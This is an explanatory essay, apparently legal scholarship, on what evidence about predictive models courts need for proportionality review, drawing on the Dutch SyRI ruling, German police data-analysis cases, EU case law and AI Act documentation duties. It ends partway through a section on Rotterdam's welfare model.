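# What model transparency a court needs for proportionality review

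## The proportionality test and the kinds of transparency

Courts in Europe, Canada, South Africa and many other places use proportionality review to decide whether the state may limit a right. The state must identify a legal basis and a legitimate aim for its measure. The judge then asks whether the measure contributes to the aim (suitability), whether another available measure would serve the aim as well while limiting the right less (necessity), and whether the harm to the right is proportionate to the benefit (fair balance). *Preserving Public Values in The Automated State* (Menéndez González and Syrrakos, 2024) links the method to a "culture of justification", in which officials owe people substantive reasons for using power over them.

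Public bodies now base many such measures on models, which are programs that calculate a prediction or classification from data, often using a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases. A judge who applies the test to one of these measures needs evidence about the model. Lawyers and engineers both call that evidence "transparency", but they use the word for several different things.

### The steps in a benefits office

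Suppose a benefits office pays a housing allowance to 200,000 households and has the staff to check 5,000 of them a year. It trains a model on the results of earlier checks to give each file a risk score, which ranks the files by the likelihood of an overpayment. The office then checks the 5,000 files with the highest scores. A check involves reviewing bank statements, asking who lives in the flat and perhaps visiting the home. The interference with rights starts before any check. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), a judgment on police software, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that automated analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose personal data go into it. On that view, the office has to justify scoring all 200,000 households.

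The scoring needs an aim and a law that permits it. Most aims pass easily, but their wording determines what the office must prove afterwards. If the office says that it fights fraud, it will have to show that the score finds fraud. A score trained on overpayments of every kind, many of them honest mistakes, does not obviously do that. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) likewise holds that doubt about an inferred personal attribute counts against suitability where the benefit depends on identifying that attribute, while a benefit shown independently of the attribute still counts in favour.

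To assess suitability, the judge needs to compare checks of high-scoring files with checks of randomly chosen files. If checks find an overpayment in 24 of 100 high-scoring files but only 8 of 100 randomly chosen ones, the score helps to find overpayments.

The necessity test compares the model with alternatives, such as a random sample, a score that uses five variables instead of fifty, or a letter reminding households to report a change of income. The German court's formula requires that no less intrusive means would be equally effective, so a gentler measure that works much worse does not count as an alternative. It is still debated whether the state must choose the least intrusive measure or merely a less intrusive one, and *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing* (2025) traces this debate through the European case law on data protection. The difference is large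 for a model, because a "least intrusive" standard could oblige the office to search through every score it might have built.

At the last step, the judge weighs the benefits of the checks against the burden they impose. With the figures above, the 5,000 checks find 1,200 overpayments, 800 more than random checks would, and 3,800 households go through a check that finds no overpayment. The judge should consider who those households are and how a check affects them, as well as the money recovered.

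### The same test in five legal texts

The steps appear in the main legal texts under different names.

| | Legal basis | Legitimate aim | Suitability | Necessity | Fair balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 8(2) | "in accordance with the law" | One from a closed list, such as the country's economic well-being | Part of "necessary in a democratic society" | Part of the same phrase | Part of the same phrase |
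| EU Charter, Article 52(1) | "provided for by law" | An objective of general interest, or the rights of others | The limit must "genuinely meet" the objective | "necessary" | Proportionality; the essence of the right must survive |
| German constitutional law | Statutory authorisation | Legitimate purpose | Suitable | Nothing less intrusive is equally effective | Proportionality in the strict sense |
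| Canada, the *Oakes* test | "prescribed by law" | Pressing and substantial objective | Rational connection | Minimal impairment | Overall proportionality |
| South African constitution, section 36 | Law of general application | Importance of the purpose | Relation between limit and purpose | Less restrictive means | Nature of the right; nature and extent of the limit |

Judges applying Article 8(2) often combine the last steps of the test. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) describes how the Dutch court that ruled against SyRI, a welfare-fraud detection system, in 2020 asked about necessity, proportionality and subsidiarity and looked for a "fair balance". South Africa's Constitutional Court weighs the factors in section 36 in one overall judgment, so weak evidence on alternatives does not necessarily end a case there. In Germany and Canada, a measure that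 fails one step fails the whole test.

Canadian courts apply the necessity step less strictly. Law360 Canada's *Mobility, emergencies, constitutional limits* cites the Supreme Court's 2009 *Hutterian Brethren* decision, which requires only that the state's choice fall within a reasonable range of alternatives.

Judges also don't give every step the same attention. The German police case concerned laws in two states, Hesse and Hamburg. Hesse's police used a platform built on Palantir software in about 14,000 cases a year. The Federal Constitutional Court dealt with suitability and necessity in one sentence each. It then found both provisions unconstitutional at the last step, because they let the police analyse data without a sufficient threshold, such as an identifiable danger. The court was judging statutes, and Hamburg had never used its power, so no performance figures for Hamburg could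 have existed. Someone who challenges a score already in use can contest suitability and necessity much more forcefully.

Some of the best-known cases about models come from courts that did not apply the proportionality test. In the United States, such cases usually rest on due process. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges have weighed the person's interest, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. Teachers in Houston brought a due process claim over a model that scored their work, and a federal court ruled on it in 2017. Such a ruling is relevant to whether people could find and correct a mistake, but it does not settle whether a less intrusive measure existed.

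In ordinary English judicial review, Williams's *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* compares the judge to a referee, who intervenes when an authority breaks a rule and not because the result looks wrong. The judge asks only whether a reasonable authority could have reached that result. When a claimant relies on a Convention right, English courts apply proportionality instead. The UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025) confirms that the court must then decide for itself whether the state violated the right. A model that passed the reasonableness test may therefore still fail on proportionality.

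### How closely the court checks, and who has to prove what

How much evidence the steps require depends first on the intensity of review, which runs from deferential to strict. According to the UK Supreme Court, the respect due to the government's view depends on the importance of the right, the degree of interference and how well placed judges are to strike the balance. In *Shvidler*, which concerned sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the majority gave ministers wide discretion. The majority required only "some plausible contribution" to the combined effect of all the sanctions to establish a rational connection. Lord Leggatt dissented on the freezing of a businessman's assets. He found no rational connection and thought judges abdicate their responsibility if they defer to ministers on fair balance.

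The more serious an interference is, the more German judges require the state to show at the last step of the test. But they can still review the state's factual assumptions leniently when the interference is serious. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021), for example, asked in its review of pandemic contact restrictions whether the legislator "could tenably assume" that the danger was as grave as it believed, given the sound information it had at the time.

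Once the claimant has shown an interference, the state usually bears the burden of justifying it. Under *Oakes*, the government has to establish every step of the test on the balance of probabilities. So if the benefits office never checked a random sample, and nobody can say whether the score predicts better than chance, the missing evidence should count against the office.

Deference can fill such a gap. In *Taylor*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a province's ban on most visitors during the first months of Covid-19. The law firm BLG (2026) reads the judgment as granting the government significant deference on complex policy even where the evidence is inconclusive. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2026) lists the reasons as rising case numbers, deaths, limited scientific certainty and the need to act fast. Hardly any of these reasons apply to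 a benefits office. It can expect some latitude because judges usually leave social spending to governments, but it uses the same score year after year and has time to test it.

Claimants must also show enough for a court to consider their complaint, which is harder when the system is secret. In the police case, the Federal Constitutional Court declined to examine whether the safeguards were adequate for self-learning systems, because the complainants had not sufficiently shown that a violation was possible.

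### Five things called transparency

**Source code and parameters.** The code is the program, and the parameters are the numbers set in training. For a score that adds up points for thirty variables, both fit on a few pages, and an expert can recalculate any household's result. A neural network is made of many connected layers of simple calculations, and a human reader can learn almost nothing from its parameters. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, distinguish making information available from making it understandable. They think a high-stakes lawsuit over an accident would justify handing over code, training data and test data, but that in many other settings code adds little to understanding.

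In **documentation of design choices**, the office discloses why it wanted a score, what it counted as "risk", which data it selected, which alternatives it rejected and what it agreed with its supplier. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose keeping such records from commissioning through model building and use to later investigation, but warn that indiscriminate disclosure can hide what matters. These documents show what the office intended and knew, but even honest ones can be wrong about how the model behaves.

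**Audit evidence.** An auditor runs the model on cases with known outcomes and counts the results. Williams explains the usual measures, including sensitivity (the share of overpayments that the score flags) and precision (the share of flagged files that contain an overpayment). The auditor doesn't need to know how the model works, but does need to know whether the files it didn't flag contained overpayments. An office that checks only high scores will not have that information.

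**Explanations.** A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases, and a local explanation accounts for one result. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) says an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases came out differently. Feature attribution, which divides a score among its inputs, addresses the first question, and a counterfactual explanation addresses the second. Both usually come from a separate method applied to the model afterwards, which can misdescribe what the model computes.

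Researchers **study a neural network's internals** by recording the activity in its hidden layers, looking for patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, then altering those patterns to see how the output changes. This requires access to the network's parameters. The method does not apply to a points table or a small decision tree, which have no hidden layers.

An office can provide one kind of transparency in detail and none of the others. A party preparing a case therefore has to work out which kind is needed for each step of the proportionality test.

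### Does the judge need to understand the model?

Cobbe and colleagues think that a judge mostly does not need to see inside the model. They point out that English administrative law has always dealt with an opaque decision-maker, the human official, by examining the process around the decision. One of its rules is that an authority must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. To apply that rule to the benefits office, a judge would look at the variables the designers chose, the training data, what the office entered about the household and what the caseworker did with the score. The judge would not need to know how the model combines the variables. They also argue that the fault often lies outside the model, in its purpose or in the assumptions behind it.

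Doshi-Velez and colleagues hold that courts can and sometimes should demand explanations of the model itself, to roughly the same standard that people have to meet. Because explanations take effort, they would have courts demand one only when the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is reason to suspect one. The last condition is hard for a household picked out by a score to meet, because it is difficult to find grounds for suspicion without information.

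European data-protection law provides another basis for demanding explanations. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) suggests that an explanation is a precondition for contesting an automated decision. Mike (2026) agrees that explainable AI is legally necessary for this, but finds it insufficient without real human oversight and other institutional safeguards. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, calls for a legal justification as well as a technical explanation.

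Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) argue in *What's in the Box?* that legal reasons alone are enough. Administrative law requires an authority to connect the facts to the statute, they say, and requiring "mathematical transparency" would hold machines to a stricter standard than caseworkers. In their example, a Danish parent claims compensation for lost earnings and is told that the child's illness is not "serious" within the meaning of the act. That explanation works because the statute supplies a criterion, but there is often no such criterion for choosing whom to check. The true reason is then that the person's score was high, and explaining the score requires explaining the model.

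The process view works best for testing legal basis and whether the office ever considered alternatives. It works less well for suitability and fair balance, because it grew out of a body of law in which judges mostly do not ask whether the result was right. A carefully documented score can still fail to detect anything. Audits can supply most of the missing evidence, with explanations adding rather little. *Bridges*, the English Court of Appeal's 2020 decision on police facial recognition, also supports the use of audit evidence. The judges faulted the force for never satisfying itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias, and they wanted, at a minimum, statistics on the sexes and races in the database. They said it was not their role to decide between the technical witnesses, but Williams observes that they then did something very similar and doubts that they could have avoided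 it.

Explanations are hard to do without when a dispute concerns a single input. Suppose a family believes its score was high because of its postcode, which it sees as a proxy for ethnic origin. The design documents will show whether the postcode was an input, and error rates by group will show whether families like this one are checked without result more often than others. Neither shows how much the postcode added to this family's score.

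## Describing the system so that a court can judge how intrusive it is

Before a judge can apply the steps of the proportionality test, the court has to be told which data the system uses, what it does with them and what happens to the people it picks out. These facts determine how serious the interference is, and a more serious interference needs a stronger justification. They are easy to leave vague, since "data analysis" can describe both a program that compares two lists of addresses and one that profiles every resident of a city.

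### SyRI, a model the state kept from the judges

The Dutch state used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "risk indication system") to find welfare fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Civil society groups sued over it in 2018. The Hague District Court's judgment of 5 February 2020, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, describes the procedure in full but contains very little about the model.

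Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies could jointly ask the Minister of Social Affairs to link their files. Paragraph 4.17 lists the 17 categories of data that the law allowed into the system. They include work, tax, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits and fines, as well as whether a person had health insurance or had to attend a civic integration programme. The judges said at paragraph 6.98 that they could hardly imagine personal data outside the list.

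An agency called the Inlichtingenbureau replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and ran the linked files through a risk model. The state explained in court that the model awarded points for each indicator, a fact that makes some circumstance plausible. One example was that a person received social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance for married couples. Less likely indicators received more points. Files below a cut-off fixed in advance dropped out, and the rest became "potential hits". The agency then restored the identities behind the hits, and analysts at the labour inspectorate chose which ones to report as worth investigating. These risk reports could stay on a register for two years without the person knowing.

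The claimants called the program a dragnet that used deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) and data mining (searching data for patterns that nobody has specified beforehand). The state replied that the program only compared existing facts with the help of a "simple decision tree". At paragraph 6.49 the judges said that they could not assess the state's claim, because the state had disclosed neither the model nor the indicators and had given them no other information that they could check objectively. The state said it withheld these details because people who knew the indicators would adapt their behaviour.

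The state's own descriptions do not obviously match. In a decision tree, each answer determines the next question, whereas a points score counts every indicator. Either can be simple, and the state may have used its terms loosely, but a judge with the points table could have settled the matter.

The judges dealt with the uncertainty by separating what the state was doing from what the law allowed it to do. They assumed, based on ministers' statements to parliament, that SyRI did not use deep learning or data mining at the time. But the statutory definition of a risk model excluded neither, and the law let the authorities adjust the model after feedback. In the judges' view, this room for change made the interference more serious, as did the amount of data, the secrecy and the effect of a risk report on the person.

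The court nevertheless did not find against SyRI on several parts of the test. The claimants argued that its projects had produced no results. The court rejected this at paragraphs 6.76 to 6.78, citing the state's uncontested figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud, and found a pressing social need for measures of this kind. It also said that the case law of the European Court of Human Rights does not require a state to establish beforehand that the instrument works. The state therefore met the suitability requirement without showing how many risk reports had led to proven fraud. The judges also left open whether the law was clear enough to serve as a legal basis.

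The scheme failed on fair balance, and the court's reasoning at paragraphs 6.86 to 6.95 is about verification throughout. The legislation contained no information on which facts could justify a finding of increased risk, and it did not describe the type of algorithm or the analysts' method. Parliament had heard a few examples, such as a person who rents several lock-up garages and registers several vehicles in a short time, but the state did not explain what evidence supported them. The state said that the inspectorate had validated the model, but the judges could not see how. They therefore could not check how the "simple decision tree" was created or what steps it contained (paragraph 6.90). A person with a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it, and someone without one could not find out whether the state had processed their data on correct grounds.

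The same gap decided the argument about discrimination. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The judges saw a risk that the model would make connections based on low social status or an immigration background, and said they could not assess whether the safeguards neutralised that risk. The inspectorate's human check did not help, because outsiders did not know how the analysts made their selection.

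The court held it against the state that nobody could verify whether SyRI discriminated, used deep learning or failed to detect fraud. It never found that SyRI did any of these things. The state may well have lost even though SyRI was only a harmless points table. At paragraph 6.102 the judges distinguished earlier Dutch rulings that had accepted file matching, because those cases involved a limited set of data and profiles based on objective criteria. The state would have had a much better case if it could have shown the same about SyRI.

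The court also had objections that disclosing the model would not have resolved (paragraphs 6.96 to 6.106). Each agency judged only whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined files before a project began. The court did leave states a possible way to keep a model confidential. It concluded at paragraph 6.95 that the law failed to provide insight into the model "or at least" further legal safeguards to compensate for the lack of insight. It did not say which safeguards would be enough, and no higher court has settled the question because the government did not appeal. The claimants won because the model was secret, but the court refused to order its disclosure and referred them to a separate administrative procedure.

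### What makes an analysis more severe

The Dutch judges had to estimate the interference with most of the facts missing. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had far more information when it ruled on police data analysis in February 2023. It questioned the two state governments, three data protection commissioners and a speaker from the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, at an oral hearing. The judges learned from the hearing and the written statements that 2,099 people had access to Hesse's platform, that it drew automatically on three police databases, and that a single radio cell query (a request for all the phones that connected to a mast) produces around 100,000 pieces of data. One of the databases held the records of witnesses and people involved in traffic accidents, and when the judges asked about such people, the Hesse interior ministry answered that nobody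 in the database was "uninvolved" in the police sense.

The court then set out, at paragraphs 75 to 102, what makes an analysis more or less severe. Its factors can serve as a checklist for other kinds of system:

| | Less severe | More severe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the data | Files the police collected themselves | Other authorities, intelligence services, social networks |
| People in the data | Suspects and their close contacts | Victims, witnesses, people who reported something |
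| Way in | An officer adds files by hand for each analysis | Whole databases flow in automatically |
| Search | Looks up a name or term from a known case | Looks for statistical peculiarities, with no case to start from |
| Result | A match, or a dangerous place | A machine's rating of how dangerous a person is |
| Program | A limited number of fixed steps | A system that refines its own profiles or creates new ones |
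| Errors | Staff can find and correct them | Frequent, or hard to trace |

The first three rows all concern the amount of data. *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, by Bergemann and Kinz (2026), treats the choice of data sets as the main way to control severity, and the two lawyers cannot see why legislators have made so little use of it. In *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, Botta (2026) takes the view that permanently merging police files is already a serious interference before anyone has run an analysis, so a description of the system needs to cover the merging as well as the search.

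The method matters because it affects whether anyone can correct a mistake. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that when matching is complex, people may be unable to trace how the software made a connection, and then neither the person concerned nor a supervisory authority can find the error. Self-learning systems add a further difficulty because they can move away from what their programmers wrote. The court held that the police may use them only with special procedural safeguards. It also observed that users can be unable to scrutinise a program even if its rules are entirely fixed, so stating that a system does not learn does not settle whether it is opaque.

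These factors decide which legal threshold applies, so a party that describes the system wrongly will argue about the wrong standard. For a serious interference, the police need at least an identifiable danger to an interest as weighty as life, liberty or the security of the state. For a less serious one, either an identifiable danger or a particularly weighty interest can be enough. If the law limits the tool to findings that officers could have made by slower manual work, the ordinary rules on using data for their original purpose may suffice.

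Both governments described their practice to make the interference look less severe. Hesse said that its officers always started from a suspected offence and assessed each case. Hamburg's parliament had replaced the term "data analysis" with "data interpretation" to show that it did not want self-learning algorithms. The court rejected both arguments because it measured severity by what the law permitted, including techniques that did not yet exist, and saw no significant difference between Hamburg's two terms. It also said that it could not review Hesse's practice more closely because the police had not documented it publicly.

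That approach suits a complaint against a statute. When a household contests a check carried out on it, the system's actual configuration should carry more weight. But an office that wants credit for restraint would be wise to cite a binding rule or technical barrier that holds it to its current practice.

The judgment also requires parliament, when it leaves technical details to the police, to oblige them to set out their criteria in general form, document them reliably and publish them. Officers must also give written reasons in each case for including particular data sets. The court explained that people rarely learn of a secret analysis and therefore rarely challenge one, so lawsuits do little to clarify the law.

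### The new German laws and the pending complaints

The judgment did not settle how much technical detail a statute must contain. As in almost three dozen earlier decisions on the information powers of security agencies, the court asked for repairs and did not reject the tool (Bäuerle 2026, *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*). Bäuerle describes a wave of new federal and state legislation since the judgment.

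Hesse amended its law in 2023. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a Berlin organisation that brings test cases on fundamental rights and had backed the first complaints, filed a new one in June 2024. In July 2025 it also challenged Article 61a of Bavaria's police act. On its *Black box Palantir* page, GFF objects that the Bavarian system lacks transparency, control mechanisms and protection against discrimination. Both complaints are pending, according to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*. In February 2026 the court declined to hear a third complaint, against North Rhine-Westphalia, after the state had rewritten its law. *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (Kurz and Eickstädt, 2026), an interview with GFF's lawyer Franziska Görlitz published on 1 December, still describes the Hesse law as before the court.

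The Hesse case could produce the first German ruling on how precisely a law has to describe a learning system. In December 2024 the state removed restrictions on artificial intelligence from its police law. In the Chaos Computer Club's submission to the court, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) list what the amended provision leaves open: which data sets the software combines, how heavily it weights them, which connections count as relevant and what threshold produces a hit. They argue that two programs could both comply with the provision and still differ fundamentally, and conclude that a court can only assume the worst case.

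Three technical points from Kurz and colleagues apply well beyond policing. The Hesse law requires a log of who accessed the platform but not of what the platform did with the data, so nobody can reconstruct whose records an analysis used. Updates can change weights and connections, and after several updates an earlier result may be impossible to reproduce. Kurz and colleagues therefore want the police to record at least which version ran, and in which configuration, at any time. They also cite press research indicating that Hesse kept feeding the same data into the platform after the 2023 judgment and merely hid some of the hits from officers. If that is right, a court can learn little about what the system processes from a screenshot of what an officer sees.

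Bavaria's experience suggests that paying for an outside review does not solve the problem either. In 2023, Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology (SIT) examined the state's Palantir software for €430,000. Kurz and colleagues report that the institute examined the software at one point in time and did not estimate how often it gives false hits. They think the versions now in use very likely differ considerably from what the institute examined.

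The Chaos Computer Club opposes this technology and supported the Bavarian complaint. Its claims about gaps in the statute are easy to check against the text, but its claims about the platform's internals rest largely on the supplier's advertising and on journalism, because the supplier treats those internals as a trade secret.

### Do criteria fixed in advance exclude machine learning?

The EU Court of Justice also considers whether the criteria were settled before the search began. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it examined a French law that required telecoms operators to automatically analyse all their users' traffic and location data for signs of a terrorist threat. The court allowed such analysis only while a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and only if a court or an independent body can effectively review it. The models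 and criteria must be specific and reliable, and they may not rest solely on sensitive data such as ethnic origin or religion. An official must re-examine every positive result before the state acts against the person. The state must also review the models regularly to keep them reliable and up to date.

*Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19, 2022) concerned an EU directive that makes airlines send passengers' booking data to a national unit, which may compare the data with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria" for detecting terrorism and serious crime. The court held at paragraph 194 that the word "pre-determined" rules out artificial intelligence in self-learning systems ("machine learning"). It said such systems can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added at paragraph 195 that, because the technology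 is opaque, it may be impossible to understand why a program flagged a passenger, and the passenger may then lose the right to an effective remedy.

Taken literally, the words in brackets would exclude any model that an algorithm has fitted to data. That reading fits poorly with the rest of the sentence, because if the court had meant every fitted model, it would have had no reason to mention change without human intervention or review.

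Suppose staff at the benefits office from the previous section use an algorithm each January to fit the weights of the risk score to the results of past checks. An official tests and approves the new weights before anyone is scored with them, and they then stay the same for a year. Now suppose that the program instead refits itself every night to the day's results. A household could then get a higher score on Tuesday under weights set overnight that nobody had seen. Paragraph 194 plainly covers the nightly version, but very probably not the yearly one.

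Paragraph 195 is a greater obstacle for the yearly version if the model is complicated. Freezing a neural network with millions of parameters makes it stable but does not explain why it flagged a particular person. The court also held, at paragraphs 210 and 211, that a judge reviewing a decision must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them. A short points table that an official has approved is stable, and a judge can examine it. A large frozen network is also stable, but whoever relies on it still has to show that its results can be understood and contested.

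The judgment therefore seems to bar models that change without review and to put a heavy burden on models that nobody can explain, but it does not bar machine learning as such. This reading may not extend to benefits systems, because the court was interpreting one word in a directive on passenger data, and most benefits laws contain no such word. The argument about remedies applies more widely, since it rests on Article 47 of the EU Charter, which applies wherever a state implements EU law. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court cited paragraph 195 in the passage that requires special safeguards for self-learning systems.

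Supplier updates are a borderline case. Kurz and colleagues quote Palantir's advertising for "continuous delivery", in which the company regularly installs new versions. An engineer has intervened in each version, so the system does not modify itself. But if nobody at the authority examines the new version, the authority no longer knows which criteria it is applying, which is close to what worried the EU judges. A dated record of each change, naming the official who approved it, would address this concern.

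### What the description must contain

The rulings point to a fairly consistent set of facts. The table lists them, gives sample entries for the benefits office (whose details are invented), and shows the documents where a party might look first. "Impact assessments" covers both the data protection assessment and the fundamental rights assessment described below.

| Fact | A usable entry | Where to look |
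| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose and target | Finds overpayments above €200 from any cause, as recorded by a caseworker after a check | Impact assessments; technical documentation |
| People covered | All 200,000 households, including children and lodgers named in the files | Impact assessments |
| Data | 50 variables from four registers, each with its origin, first purpose and deletion date | Data protection impact assessment |
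| Method | A weighted sum of the variables; software fitted the weights to 30,000 earlier checks | Technical documentation |
| Selection rule | The 5,000 highest scores each year; the head of department set the number | Technical documentation; internal instructions |
| Changes | Staff refit the weights each January; a named official approves them; the office archives old versions | Technical documentation; change log |
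| Output | A number from 0 to 100, visible to 60 caseworkers for twelve months | Data protection impact assessment; access rules |
| Consequences | A request for bank statements, sometimes a home visit; no automatic stop to payments | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
| Human role | The caseworker may drop a file and must record why | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
| Notice and records | A letter tells the household that a score led to the check; a log shows which data it used | Impact assessments; log rules |
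| Tests | Who tested which version, when, on which cases, with which errors | Technical documentation |
| Outer limits | What the statute and the supplier's contract would allow beyond current use | Statute; contract |

The description "a simple statistical model compares existing data" gives a court almost none of the information it needs to judge how intrusive a system is. The Dutch state gave the court in The Hague a similar description.

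Even a complete table is only the office's claim until someone can check it. The most direct evidence is the list of weights, with the inputs and scores for a sample of files. If the model is too large to recalculate by hand, the office can preserve the exact version and let an expert run it on the same inputs. The expert should choose the sample. The statement should also distinguish what the office has confirmed from what its supplier has told it, since the same document will often contain both.

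**The data protection impact assessment** is usually the first place to look. Under Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry one out before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The assessment must systematically describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. A separate EU directive places a similar duty on the police.

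Such an assessment can be out of date or too general. In the SyRI case the state relied on one it had carried out for the legislation as a whole, before the GDPR applied. The Hague District Court could not tell whether it met the GDPR's requirements. The court also wanted to know why the state had not assessed each project separately, since the interference was serious and there had been only five projects. A party who receives an impact assessment should therefore compare its date and version with those of the model in use.

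**The technical documentation** required by the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 describes the model in more detail. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, must draw it up for every high-risk system. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's purpose and version, its general logic and main design choices, what it is supposed to optimise, where the training data came from and how people selected and labelled them, the arrangements for human oversight, the test results, and the changes over the system's lifetime. Most of the facts in the table above would appear there. The documentation is for supervisory authorities and the provider doesn't have to publish it, so a claimant will usually need a court order or an authority's help to obtain it.

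The public body that uses the system carries out the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires the body to describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm could follow, how human oversight works and what happens if something goes wrong. Where a data protection assessment already covers a point, the fundamental rights assessment may build on it. Neither assessment replaces the technical documentation, because the public body can describe its own procedure in detail and still know little about the model.

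These duties depend on how the Act classifies the system. Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that tools for automated police analysis regularly count as high-risk. In a separate statement on a draft police law for Lower Saxony, Pfeffer (2026) says that powers to use such tools must satisfy EU law as well as the German judgment, except where national security is at stake. An authority that considers its tool in a listed field not to be high-risk should have a document explaining why, and Kurz and colleagues argue that the Hesse police would have to produce one.

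For benefits, the Act's list covers systems that evaluate eligibility or help to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim payments. It is debatable whether the list also covers a score that only selects files for a check. A points table whose rules people wrote entirely by hand may not count as "artificial intelligence" under the Act. SyRI could conceivably have fallen outside the list too, but a court would have needed a description of it just as much.

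Under the 2024 text of the Act, the duties for these high-risk uses apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the applicable date is the one in the Act as amended. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring high-risk systems they already used into compliance. For an older system, the court may have to rely on the data protection assessment, the supplier's contract and the answers to the judges' questions at the hearing.

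## Showing that the model serves its purpose

To satisfy the suitability step, an office that relies on a predictive model has to show that the model predicts what the law is concerned with. The office also has to show that the version now in use finds this more often than chance would among the people it now scores. Both are needed because a model can beat chance by a wide margin and still predict the wrong thing.

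### An overpayment is not fraud

A model learns from labels, the recorded outcomes of past cases, and predicts those outcomes regardless of what the office calls the score. Fraud requires intent, but Gilman notes in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that most of what officials in the United States called welfare fraud before the pandemic was honest mistakes with complex rules, or theft by others such as caseworkers. If an office labels every overpayment "fraud" and trains a model on those labels, the model will mostly learn to predict who makes mistakes. It could easily give a cleaner with irregular wages a higher score than someone who commits fraud carefully.

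The office can correct the mismatch by using a narrower label, such as cases in which a caseworker established intent, but that usually leaves far fewer cases to learn from. Or it can state a broader aim, such as correcting wrong payments. That aim is also legitimate, but it justifies less. A home visit, for example, is easier to defend when the office suspects fraud than when someone forgot to report a change of address. A judge should hold the office to the aim it gave when it adopted the score, because a good lawyer can later find some aim to fit almost any model.

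### Base rate, precision, recall and lift

An office can test whether a model beats chance by comparing the errors found in the files the model scores highest with those found in a random sample. In an invented example, an office holds 200,000 files, 10% of which contain an error. Staff find 1,000 errors in 10,000 files chosen at random and 3,000 in the 10,000 files with the highest scores.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
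| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | Share of all files that contain an error | 10% |
| Precision | Share of the model's selection that contains an error | 3,000 of 10,000, or 30% |
| Recall (also called sensitivity) | Share of all the errors that the model's selection catches | 3,000 of 20,000, or 15% |
| Lift | Precision divided by base rate | 30% divided by 10%, or 3 |

A lift of 1 means that the model selects files no better than random selection would. Precision means little without the base rate, since a precision of 30% would be barely better than random selection if 29% of all files contained an error. Accuracy, the share of files that a model classifies correctly, is an even worse measure here. If 10% of files contained an error, a program that cleared everybody would be 90% accurate without finding any of the errors.

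All these figures depend on how many files the office checks. With 10,000 checks, even a perfect model would catch only half of the 20,000 errors. If the office checked more files, recall would rise, but precision would normally fall because the extra files have lower scores. A party that quotes a lift should therefore say at which cut-off the office measured it.

The random sample can be much smaller than 10,000. With 500 random checks, the office would find about 50 errors and could be fairly confident that the base rate lies between 7.4% and 12.6%. That puts the lift between roughly 2.4 and 4, which is enough to rule out chance. Establishing a lift of 1.1 would take many thousands of checks. Random checks also intrude on people whom nobody suspects, which is a good reason to keep the sample small, but not to skip it.

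### What a lift of 3 leaves unknown

The model in the example misses 17,000 errors. The office knows this only because the random checks supplied a base rate.

The lift also counts a €20 error the same as a €5,000 error. Suppose the model's 3,000 errors average €150, while the 1,000 from the random checks average €600. The model has found €450,000 in errors and the random checks have found €600,000. If the office aims to protect public money, its model does worse than random checks despite a lift of 3.

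Labels can also be unreliable. Caseworkers who see a high score may search harder and find more errors, so part of the lift may come from their effort. The office can prevent this by mixing the random files with the high-scoring ones and not telling caseworkers which is which. The problem is deeper if past checks concentrated on one neighbourhood, because the records will then contain many errors from there and few from elsewhere, even if people make mistakes at the same rate everywhere. A model trained on those records will learn to give people from that neighbourhood high scores, and it will appear accurate when tested on the same records.

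### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, spent two years obtaining the details and examined the model with the magazine WIRED. The model combined 500 small decision trees, each correcting mistakes made by the ones before it, and turned 315 inputs into a score between 0 and 1. The inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city ranked about 30,000 recipients and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores. Some only had to show documents, while others received home visits at which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

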